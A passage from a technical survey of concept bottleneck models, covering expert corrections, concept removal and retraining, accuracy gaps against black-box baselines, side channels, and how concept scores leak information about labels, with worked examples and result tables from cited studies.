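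On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts available, corrections gave MixCEM up to about 48% higher accuracy than the ordinary concept embedding model and 41% higher than the version trained with corrections. Corrected models still didn't always recover the accuracy they had on clean images. The method also doesn't help much if the noise hides a concept from the expert, since nobody can correct it.

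### Experts who make mistakes

When the person may be wrong, asking is worthwhile only if the person is more reliable than the model on that question. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets each concept predictor hand a question to a person instead of answering "yes" or "no". A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, whoever gives it, and handing over a question adds a penalty of λ.

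Suppose the model would be wrong about a bird's throat 30% of the time, and λ is 0.05. Deferring to an expert who is right 80% of the time has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is below 0.30, so the model should defer. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the model should use its own prediction. The label predictor can also defer the final label to a person.

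Pugnana and colleagues simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. The results depend heavily on λ. On synthetic data with a perfect expert and λ below 0.05, the system left every final decision to the expert, so the perfect accuracy was entirely the expert's. Training also requires examples of the expert's own answers, including mistakes, and most datasets don't have these examples.

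### Removing a concept from the model

A correction repairs one prediction, so a systematic fault returns with the next image. If a classifier recognises waterbirds partly by the beach behind them, no correction to a single photograph will stop it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, have a person delete such concepts from the model and then retrain it. Their method, CBDebug, has four steps after the deletion:

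1. Score every training image for the deleted concepts, using the old concept predictor.
2. Train a small classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If it gives an image's pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η). A waterbird on a beach, with η = 0.2, gets 0.25, while a waterbird in a forest, with η = 0.8, gets 4.
3. Blend pictures of unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, into some of the images with low weights, leaving their labels unchanged.
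4. Retrain the model on the weighted images.

Six people chose which concepts to delete from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which uses written concepts, and from PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and background. Waterbirds and MetaShift are datasets with backgrounds or settings known to be misleading.

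| Worst-group accuracy | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone made the post-hoc models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models, with only about 10 to 30 concepts, had relied so heavily on the background that little else was left after deletion. After ordinary retraining on the same biased photographs, the post-hoc model relied on other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, its main concepts described the birds.

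The results for post-hoc models on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the six sessions. Deleting concepts can also reduce accuracy on typical images. When a language model chose the deletions for a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Each deletion applies to the whole task, so a user can't remove "beach" as evidence for one class and keep it for another.

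## Measuring what the explanation costs in accuracy

A concept-query classifier can be less accurate than a black box because its questions leave out relevant information, it answers them wrongly, its label predictor combines the answers badly, or it stops asking too soon. Each problem needs a different fix. To find out which problem is lowering accuracy, a builder can compare several classifiers on the same task, adding one restriction at a time.

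### Locating the loss

Chattopadhyay and colleagues published such a comparison for the generative version of information pursuit. Their black box receives the whole input. A neural network and the generative model each receive the answers to every question. The chain contains only the answers to the questions that information pursuit selected.

| Accuracy | Black box | Network, all answers | Generative model, all answers | Chain |
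|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.7% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 76.7% |
| News topics | 86.5% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Digits | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Japanese characters | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Clothing | 96.7% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 85.6% |

On birds, replacing the photograph with all 312 answers lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and cutting the list to an average of 14.7 answers lowers it by less than 0.1 more. On news topics, using the full list lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and asking about 199 words instead of 1,000 lowers it by another 0.5. A better way of choosing questions would therefore hardly improve accuracy on either task. A better label predictor would hardly improve it either, since the two classifiers that receive all the answers are within a point of each other on every dataset.

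Digits show the opposite pattern. The 676 patches cover the whole image, so the full list of answers loses only the shades of grey, which lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points. Stopping after an average of 5.2 patches, which reveal at most 47 of the 784 pixels, lowers it by another 2.3 points. The classifier stopped once a digit reached a probability of 99%, but it was right only 96.8% of the time, so the generative model was overconfident. The total loss of 3 points raises the number of errors per 10,000 digits from 17 to 322, a factor of about 19, while the error rate on birds rises from 17.3% to 23.3%, a factor of about 1.3.

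Replacing the input with the full list of answers can lower accuracy because the questions miss information or because some answers are wrong. For news topics, a program checks whether each word occurs, so the answers are never wrong and the whole loss comes from the questions, which ignore word order. The same is true of clothing, where converting the pictures to black and white makes shirts hard to tell from pullovers. For birds, a network answers the questions and gets some wrong. The recorded answers identify every species, which suggests that wrong answers cause the whole loss, although some answers counted as wrong may concern features that the photograph doesn't show.

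Marcou and colleagues measured separately how much accuracy is lost to missing questions and to wrong answers. They reduced the concept lists for birds and animals, then trained a linear classifier on the true answers and a bottleneck on predicted yes-or-no answers. With nine of the 85 animal concepts, the true answers gave 76.2% accuracy, the predicted answers 68.2%, and the black box 92.5%. Missing questions therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 points and wrong answers by another 8. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the true answers gave 84.9% and the predicted answers only 47.9%, so wrong answers were the bigger problem.

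### Whether a loss is unavoidable

According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, many researchers believe that interpretability must reduce accuracy. One argument is that a classifier computes its answers from the input, so the answers can't contain more information about the label than the input does. The best possible predictor that uses only the answers can therefore match the best one that uses the input, but can't beat it. Debot and Marra (2025) add a practical argument in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They consider an accuracy gap inevitable because people can rarely write a concept list that captures everything the label depends on.

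The mathematical limit applies to ideal predictors, but real ones learn from limited data. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models slightly outperformed their black box on the knee task, which the concepts largely define, partly because of the extra concept labels. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, because simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. Her argument doesn't help with the news task. Whether a word occurs is a meaningful feature, but even a neural network that received all 1,000 answers was 15 points less accurate than a model that read the text.

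A third view is that the gap depends on the question set, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide evidence for it. When they replaced their 170 concepts with 206 from ConceptNet, the gap to the original model on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.1 to 5.5 points. The new list was only slightly longer, so its length can't explain much of the improvement, but how the concepts were scored also changed.

The question set alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. With the same eight concepts, the gap in AUC between the original model and the concept-based one was 0.016 on one collection of skin lesions and 0.085 on another (0.821 against 0.736). Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original model, which is hard to accept for the second.

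The accuracy gap can also be smaller than the answers to the concept questions alone would allow. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested an artificial task in which the label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the concepts are whether each number is positive. The two signs determine the label when they agree, which is about half the time, and otherwise leave both labels equally likely, so perfect answers allow about 75% accuracy. A bottleneck with yes-or-no answers reached 77.8%, which is within sampling error of that limit. A bottleneck with probabilities reached 98.4%, almost the same as the black box, so its scores must have carried information about the sizes of the numbers as well as their signs.

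### Concept embedding models

A builder who can't write better questions can let each concept carry more information. A concept embedding model represents each concept with two vectors, **c**⁺ for "present" and **c**⁻ for "absent". One small layer, shared by all the concepts, computes the concept's probability p from the two vectors, and the model mixes them according to p. A linear label predictor then receives all the mixtures. For birds, each mixture has 16 numbers, so the predictor receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

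Suppose the vectors for "yellow belly" have two numbers each, and a photograph gives **c**⁺ = (0.8, 0.3), **c**⁻ = (−0.2, 0.5) and p = 0.9. The label predictor receives 0.9**c**⁺ + 0.1**c**⁻ = (0.70, 0.32). Another photograph can have the same p but different vectors, and therefore a different mixture.

The table compares this design with ordinary bottlenecks and with a hybrid that adds unnamed numbers to the concept scores. All the models use a linear label predictor. In XOR, the label is whether exactly one of two concepts is present. In Dot, the two concepts don't determine the label. For faces, each label is a combination of eight attributes, but the models have questions about only six, so even perfect answers leave four possible labels.

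| Accuracy | Yes-or-no answers | Probabilities | Hybrid | Concept embeddings | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Dot | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Birds | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Faces | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

The extra numbers in concept embeddings make up for missing questions in Dot and for an overly simple label predictor in XOR. The advantage over the black box on birds and faces is less impressive than it looks, because the black box was trained without concept labels. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, concept embeddings brought no benefit when all 112 bird concepts were available.

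This model is more accurate, but its answers no longer determine its prediction. Two photographs with identical concept scores can get different labels, and the explanation doesn't show why. Each vector can hold information besides whether its concept is present. In the vectors for "white wings", for example, birds of the same species lie close together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information still passes through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole of each vector, but that supervision only requires that the concept's presence can be predicted from the vector. They also suggest that a wrong vector still carries information about the label, which would explain why the model tolerates a few mistaken corrections better than an ordinary bottleneck does.

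### Side channels and residuals

A side channel takes information from the input to the label predictor without passing through the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid adds one to a post-hoc bottleneck:

label score = g(concept scores) + r(f(x))

The concept-based part g is trained first and then frozen. A residual predictor r is then trained on the network's embedding f(x) to correct the remaining errors.

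| | Concepts only | With residual | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Birds, accuracy | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Objects in scenes, average precision | 74.1% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUC | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUC | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

The residual adds a term to the explanation that corresponds to no named concept. The invented bird classifier introduced earlier gave one photograph a score of −0.65 and rejected the species. If a residual adds 1.5, the score becomes 0.85 and the probability 0.70, so the classifier accepts the species even though the concepts count against it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed predictions when the concepts alone gave the wrong label, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

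Corrections still work in this design, because r stays fixed and a corrected concept moves the score by the same amount as before. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding such a residual improved predictions slightly and had no significant effect on how strongly those predictions responded to corrections. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' comparison, correcting concepts had little effect on the hybrid, which learned its concepts and unnamed numbers together, presumably because the label predictor relied on the unnamed numbers.

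Debot and Marra measure this reliance by replacing the side channel's values with a distribution that is the same for every input, such as the average over the training data. The score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same, so 100% means that the side channel never changes the label. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, the bound they use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%, wider than the 58% to 62% they state.

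Models trained only for accuracy scored low, and they relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient. In one such task, the label was the sum of two handwritten digits and the concepts identified the digits. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. A linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and its large weights moved from the side channel's unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit sums, however, linear models were accurate only when they depended fully on the side channel, and very inaccurate when they didn't use it. They needed the side channel to represent combinations of digits, so a more expressive label predictor would be a better fix than the penalty.

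Residual stochastic bottlenecks, which Marcou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, add 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables and update them when a person corrects a related concept. The table shows accuracy before any corrections.

| Concepts available | Birds, 112 | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
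| Stochastic bottleneck with residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The residual adds less than a point of accuracy with the full lists, while with the short lists it adds 19 points on birds and 23 on animals. But perfect answers to the nine animal questions allow only 76.2% accuracy, so at least 15 points of the 91.8% accuracy depend on information missing from the explanation.

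Training also has to keep the classifier from relying too heavily on the residual. Marcou and colleagues add a penalty for labels that are still wrong after all the concepts have been corrected. A version with 500 unnamed variables barely responded to corrections without this penalty, but with it, correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%.

### Adding questions

Asking more questions can close the accuracy gap without adding numbers that don't correspond to a named concept. In *Concepts from Representations*, average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a bird dataset rose with the number of concepts and almost levelled off at 300, although 50 gave reasonable results. But more concepts make the explanation longer, and because long lists of random words can also be accurate, it is less certain that the concepts' meanings matter.

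A classifier with a long list of concepts can still explain some images with only a few. Stammer and colleagues put their concepts in a fixed order and cut the list off at a random point at each training step. The label predictor learns to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so it can stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with more than 90% confidence and three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it needed 14 to reach 95%.

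Tapli and colleagues keep the questions unchanged and train the bottleneck to match the predictions of a linear classifier on the same image features. This narrows the accuracy gap, but the bottleneck may also learn the classifier's mistakes.

### Gaps in recent comparisons

De Santis and colleagues also tested their bottlenecks on skin lesions and with longer explanations. The "longer explanations" column shows the mean accuracy across six limits on the number of contributing concepts, from 5 to 30.

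| | Concepts in the list | About five concepts | Longer explanations | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 278 | 73.7% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 73 | 72.8% | 75.5% | 79.4% |

The gap is 3 to 7 points with short explanations and 2.5 to 4 points with longer ones. It is largest on skin lesions in both cases.

*Concepts from Representations* reports much smaller gaps using a larger CLIP network. Its bottleneck was 84.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% for a linear classifier on the same features. The figures were 84.8% and 84.5% on birds, and 81.4% and 83.2% on skin lesions. Across 11 datasets, the bottleneck was 0.4 percentage points less accurate on average. Since this method rebuilds CLIP's embedding, its high accuracy is weak evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after. The result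 on skin lesions may be weaker because a general-purpose language model described the images, and such models can lack the specialist vocabulary.

Stammer and colleagues' model also came within two points of their black box's accuracy on skin lesions, but it needed far more concepts than on most other tasks. Medical images are thus the hardest case in all three comparisons, and they are also where people most want explanations. None of the black boxes was a frontier multimodal model of 2026. A stronger black box would widen these gaps unless the builder could base the bottleneck on the same model.

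### What to report

A reader can interpret an accuracy gap only if the builder reports the following:

1. **The same backbone for every model.** The backbone is the pretrained network that processes the input. On birds, the black boxes of Yuksekgonul, Marcou, De Santis and their colleagues reached 61.2%, 68.6% and 76.7%, and the one in *Concepts from Representations* reached 84.5%. Differences between papers can therefore reflect the backbone more than the concepts.
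2. **A strong black-box baseline.** On sentences from medical abstracts, one of Stammer and colleagues' bottlenecks beat its black box by 16 points but was only 43.8% accurate. Another black box on the same task reached 76%. If the bottleneck had concept labels, the builder should also report a black box that learned from them.
3. **An all-answers baseline.** A flexible classifier that receives every answer separates the loss from the questions and answers from the loss due to a simple label predictor or a short chain. Where true answers exist, the same classifier trained and tested on them separates missing questions from wrong answers.
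4. **The number of concepts,** both in the whole list and in a typical explanation, with accuracy at several lengths.
5. **Concept accuracy for each concept,** measured against labels for the individual inputs where possible.
6. **Accuracy with any side channel switched off,** and how often switching it off changes the prediction. For a concept embedding model, the builder can replace each concept's two vectors with their averages over the training data.
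7. **The variation between training runs.** Marcou and colleagues' black box for birds scored 68.6% in one set-up and 64.8% in another that differed only in its concept list, which a black box doesn't use. Saralajew and Pastor (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, likewise warn against reading too much into differences in accuracy on this dataset.

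## Detecting information that the answers do not state

A concept score can help predict the label in ways unrelated to its concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species of bird both have red wings, but only species A is striped. The question set covers red wings but not stripes. The concept predictor gives "red wing" a slightly higher score when the bird is striped, and the label predictor has learned to predict species A when that score is above 0.85.

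| Bird | Is the wing red? | Score for "red wing" | Predicted species | Prediction after setting the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped (species A) | yes | 0.9 | A | A |
| Plain (species B) | yes | 0.8 | B | A |

A reader would take both scores as "yes", so both birds get the same explanation even though their predictions differ. If a user confirms that the plain bird's wing is red by setting the score to 1, the prediction changes from right to wrong.

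### Leakage about the label and between concepts

Let cᵢ be the correct answer to question i, ĉᵢ the concept score and y the label. I(a; b) is the information gain about b from learning a, also called mutual information. A score leaks information about the label if

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

Both species have red wings, so the correct answer provides 0 bits of information about the species, while the score provides 1 bit.

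A score can also leak information about another concept, which means that

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

If the question set also asked about stripes, the score for "red wing" would leak information about that concept. The right-hand side matters because many concepts are related in reality. For example, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread). Even a perfect grade score therefore provides some information about the stage, and only information beyond that is leakage. This leakage can still be dangerous, because doctors assess grade and stage separately when they plan treatment.

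### Irrelevant questions that predict the label

Joint training encourages leakage because extra information about the label in the concept scores can lower the label loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the label does not influence the scores. They trained a network to answer "Is it a 4?" and "Is it a 5?" on a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5, so the correct answer was always "no". A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even, with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

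The scores were useful because a network's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it contains information about where the image lies relative to the others. Both scores correlated strongly with the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The example is extreme, because the concept predictor was trained without any "yes" answers, but it shows that high label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are relevant.

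Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random ones. Each was a random boundary through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
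| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received the pixels was 99% accurate. The difference between the two columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. The rise in the middle column is a separate problem, because each yes-or-no answer there contains only what its question asks. The answers to enough arbitrary questions together describe the image, as the experiments with random words also showed.

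The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices. In a task with two input numbers and three mutually exclusive concepts, the correct answers gave 74.5% accuracy. The scores of a sequentially trained predictor gave 95.9%, or 89.5% when a logistic function limited the scores to between 0 and 1.

### When a concept is missing

An incomplete question set makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and set the label to "yes" if at least two were positive. The three concepts were whether each number was positive. Without the third concept, correct answers determine the label only when the first two agree, so they allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only the first two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

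One experiment tested for the missing information by measuring how well each score predicted each concept. When the model had questions about only the first two concepts, their scores should have predicted the third no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), but each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. Some leakage remained even when the model had all three questions and so had no missing information to make up for. Each score then predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

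Two obvious fixes failed. Giving the model an extra unnamed number did not reliably make that number encode the missing concept. The number's AUC for the concept averaged 0.4 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Making the scores uncorrelated didn't work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, but u determines u².

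### How much leakage harms the answers

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how several scores can encode information together. An animal classifier might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for every cat, and slightly lower for every dog. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

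The study compared bottlenecks on birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. Each patient's label was an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for findings such as "mild fever" (1 point) and "severe hypotension" (3 points). These findings were the 22 concepts. Both question sets were complete, so missing questions can't explain the differences. An explanation counts as right only if all its answers are right.

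| Bottleneck | Birds: all answers right | Birds: label right | Patients: all answers right | Patients: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Probabilities, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Probabilities, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| Probabilities, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
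| Yes or no, with dependence between concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 answered all 112 concept questions correctly for only 0.1% of the birds, yet it identified the species of 82.1%. The 0.1% is less bad than it looks, because a model with 94% accuracy on each concept would get the same result if its mistakes were independent. It is more telling that this model identified species better than the λ = 1 model, which answered the questions far more accurately.

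Havasi and colleagues also attribute the difference between 48.1% and 68.0% to leakage, but that is doubtful because the concept predictors in the independent and yes-or-no bottlenecks have the same training objective, and labels influence neither. A more likely reason is that the yes-or-no model trained for 150 passes through the bird data and the independent model for 60. On the patient data, where both trained for the same number of passes, their answers were equally accurate.

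When Havasi and colleagues supplied correct answers, the sequential and joint models often got worse, because each correction erased the extra information encoded in the score it replaced. This harm isn't inevitable, since Koh and colleagues had seen large gains from correcting joint models that classified birds.

### Why predicting the concept is not enough

A concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise the score for containing other information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends some leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, but he accepts that accurate concept predictions alone don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

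A leak may barely increase the concept loss, as in the example of the two red-winged species. If every red-winged bird scored 0.85, the average concept loss would be −ln 0.85 = 0.1625. With scores of 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, it would be 0.1643. The label predictor could use this difference in scores to reduce its loss from ln 2 = 0.69, the loss for guessing between two species, to nearly zero. The leak would lower the joint training loss even with λ = 100, where the extra concept loss would add only 0.17.

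Minimal concept bottleneck models add the missing maximum. They replace each score with a random value zᵢ, drawn from a distribution that depends on the image, and train a second distribution q that depends only on the correct answer. The added penalty is the average difference between the two:

I(zᵢ; x | cᵢ) ≤ E[ D_KL( p(zᵢ | x) ‖ q(zᵢ | cᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand side is the information zᵢ contains about the image beyond the answer to its question. It is hard to compute, but it can never exceed the right-hand side, which researchers can reduce during training. This approach is a form of the information bottleneck, a method for keeping only the information relevant to a chosen target.

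If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the penalty for one image is (μ(x) − m(cᵢ))² / 2σ², where μ(x) is the centre for this image and m(cᵢ) is the centre for its correct answer. Suppose m is 0.85 for "yes" and σ is 0.1. The striped bird at 0.9 and the plain bird at 0.8 each have a penalty of 0.05² / 0.02 = 0.125. The penalty is zero when every red-winged bird has the same centre, so the stripes no longer affect the score.

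The second distribution also makes corrections better defined. A correction to "yes" can use a value from q for "yes" instead of the 95th percentile of the training logits. The label predictor would normally receive such a value for that answer. The theoretical guarantees for corrections in these models depend on this restriction. However, the restriction can't supply missing information, so if no question covers stripes, the label predictor can't distinguish the two species even when the score is perfectly minimal.

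### Measuring leakage

Moreau and colleagues use two scores from earlier research on bottlenecks for images. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the label, as a fraction of the label's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)))

In the example of the two species, CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If the score were 0.85 for both species, CTL would be 0.

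The difficult step is estimating the information in a continuous score from a limited number of examples. Sorting the scores into bins is simple, but the result changes in jumps, so training can't use it to adjust the network. Moreau and colleagues instead place a small bell curve on each example's score and add the curves up to estimate how common each score is. They do this for all the examples together and for each class separately, and compute

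Î(ĉ; y) = (1/N) Σₙ log[ p̂(ĉₙ | yₙ) / p̂(ĉₙ) ]

where N is the number of examples. The estimate for an example leaves out its own curve. If a score is more common within a class than in the whole dataset, it provides information about that class.

The earlier research that introduced the two scores identified three main causes of leakage:

- Too little weight on the concept loss, as with λ = 0.01 in the bird models.
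- A question set that leaves out something the label depends on.
- A label predictor that is too simple for the task, such as a weighted sum when the label depends on a combination of concepts. Joint training can then move the scores until a weighted sum works.

Moreau and colleagues found that, on news photographs with summaries, the concepts that models predicted least accurately leaked the most information about the label, and that concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. These are correlations within jointly trained models, so they don't show that making the answers more accurate would stop the leakage.

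Low CTL and ICL values don't rule out leakage. In the cat-and-dog code, suppose the score for "fur" is 0.8 + t + d and the score for "tail" is 0.8 + t − d, where d is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. If t varies by about 0.1 between photographs for reasons unrelated to the species, each score alone does little to distinguish cats from dogs, so both CTL values are low. But the difference between the scores is 2d, which is 0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog. ICL may detect that the scores vary together, but it wouldn't show that the label predictor can use their difference.

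Both measures also depend on the reference answers. Moreau and colleagues use similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, which can themselves contain information beyond the concept. A CTL of zero then means only that the classifier's score contains no more information about the label than the reference score does.

Havasi and colleagues measure the incentive to leak instead. Their completeness score is

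C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

the share of the available information about the label that the correct answers contain. It is 1 for a complete question set and 0 for an irrelevant one. To estimate it, they train a model with extra unnamed yes-or-no variables and compare its predictions with and without them. On birds, C reached 1 before the question set was good enough for the highest accuracy from correct answers. The remaining questions were about features that some photographs don't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Those answers help a person who knows them, but the image doesn't contain them.

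Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to compare how well probabilities and yes-or-no answers predict the label. If the probabilities do much better, they probably contain information that the questions don't cover. Probabilities also legitimately help by showing how certain each answer is, so a gap is only a reason to look closer. An expert may then be able to split a vague concept into more specific ones or add the missing question.

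### What the remedies cost

Rounding predicted probabilities to yes-or-no answers removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but it also discards real uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues therefore draw 200 sets of yes-or-no answers from the probabilities, predict the label from each set and average the results. If the predicted probability of a red wing is 0.9 for a striped bird and 0.8 for a plain one, the answer is "yes" in about 180 sets for the striped bird and about 160 for the plain one, so the final probability can still differ a little. But the label predictor was trained only on correct answers, so it could not learn that 0.9 means "striped".

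Independent training protects a bottleneck with probabilities for the same reason, but it greatly lowers accuracy when questions are missing. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent bottleneck was 47.6% accurate, while a model with unnamed numbers reached 73.3%.

Drawing each yes-or-no answer separately can also produce impossible combinations. Suppose every animal in the data has either fur or scales but not both, and the concept predictor, given an unclear photograph, assigns each a probability of 50%. A quarter of the sets of answers drawn will describe an animal with both, and another quarter an animal with neither, so half of the label predictor's inputs will be impossible.

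Havasi and colleagues therefore predict each concept from the image and all the previous answers. If the answer for "fur" is "yes", the next network can give "scales" a probability near zero. In their comparison, this raised label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% on birds and from 46.6% to 48.5% on patients. These accuracies are close to or above those of the best leaky models. When a person corrects the answer for a concept that comes late in the order, the method gives more weight to the sets of earlier answers that made the corrected answer likely, so the correction also affects the earlier answers.

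The drawback is that training takes longer. Based on the reported times, it took about 4.6 hours on the bird data, compared with 53 minutes for an ordinary bottleneck, and 58 minutes on the patient data, compared with 8 minutes.

Moreau and colleagues reduce leakage with a penalty. For each concept, they add

([Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))²

to the training loss. Squaring the difference penalises a score for containing too little information about the label as well as too much, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its answers useless. On the news, the full method was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a jointly trained model without the penalty. The penalty covers leakage about the label one concept at a time. Moreau and colleagues expect leakage between concepts to fall along with it because the two tend to occur together, but a code spread over several scores could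 escape.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the aim of removing all leakage. Real question sets are usually incomplete, because experts can't foresee every relevant concept and labelling is expensive. With an incomplete set, a bottleneck without leakage can't be accurate, and he argues that few people will accept a large loss of accuracy to get a better explanation. The extra information has to reach the label predictor, so the builder should control where it goes.

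He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the correct answers and R the extra information in the model. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label and that the answers miss:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the model that a correction changes:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

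Here C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction to concept i changes, Rᵢ is the extra information stored with it, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The model with the red-winged birds fails this test because it stores information about the stripes in the same number that a correction overwrites. If a separate number held that information, a user could confirm the red wing without changing the predicted species. Both sides of the debate would therefore reject the classifier in the opening table, but they disagree about whether the separate number is acceptable.

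Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding the label loss that the model would have if a person corrected every concept. He proves that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency if the corrections are already localised and the label predictor is flexible enough. He has no such proof for localisation, but argues that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that it is simpler to use a corrected concept where it already is than to store a second copy elsewhere. For a concept embedding model, the extra loss increased training time by only about 10%.

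His main test uses the 22 bird concepts and a bottleneck with 500 unnamed numbers.

| | Independent bottleneck | With 500 unnamed numbers and the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

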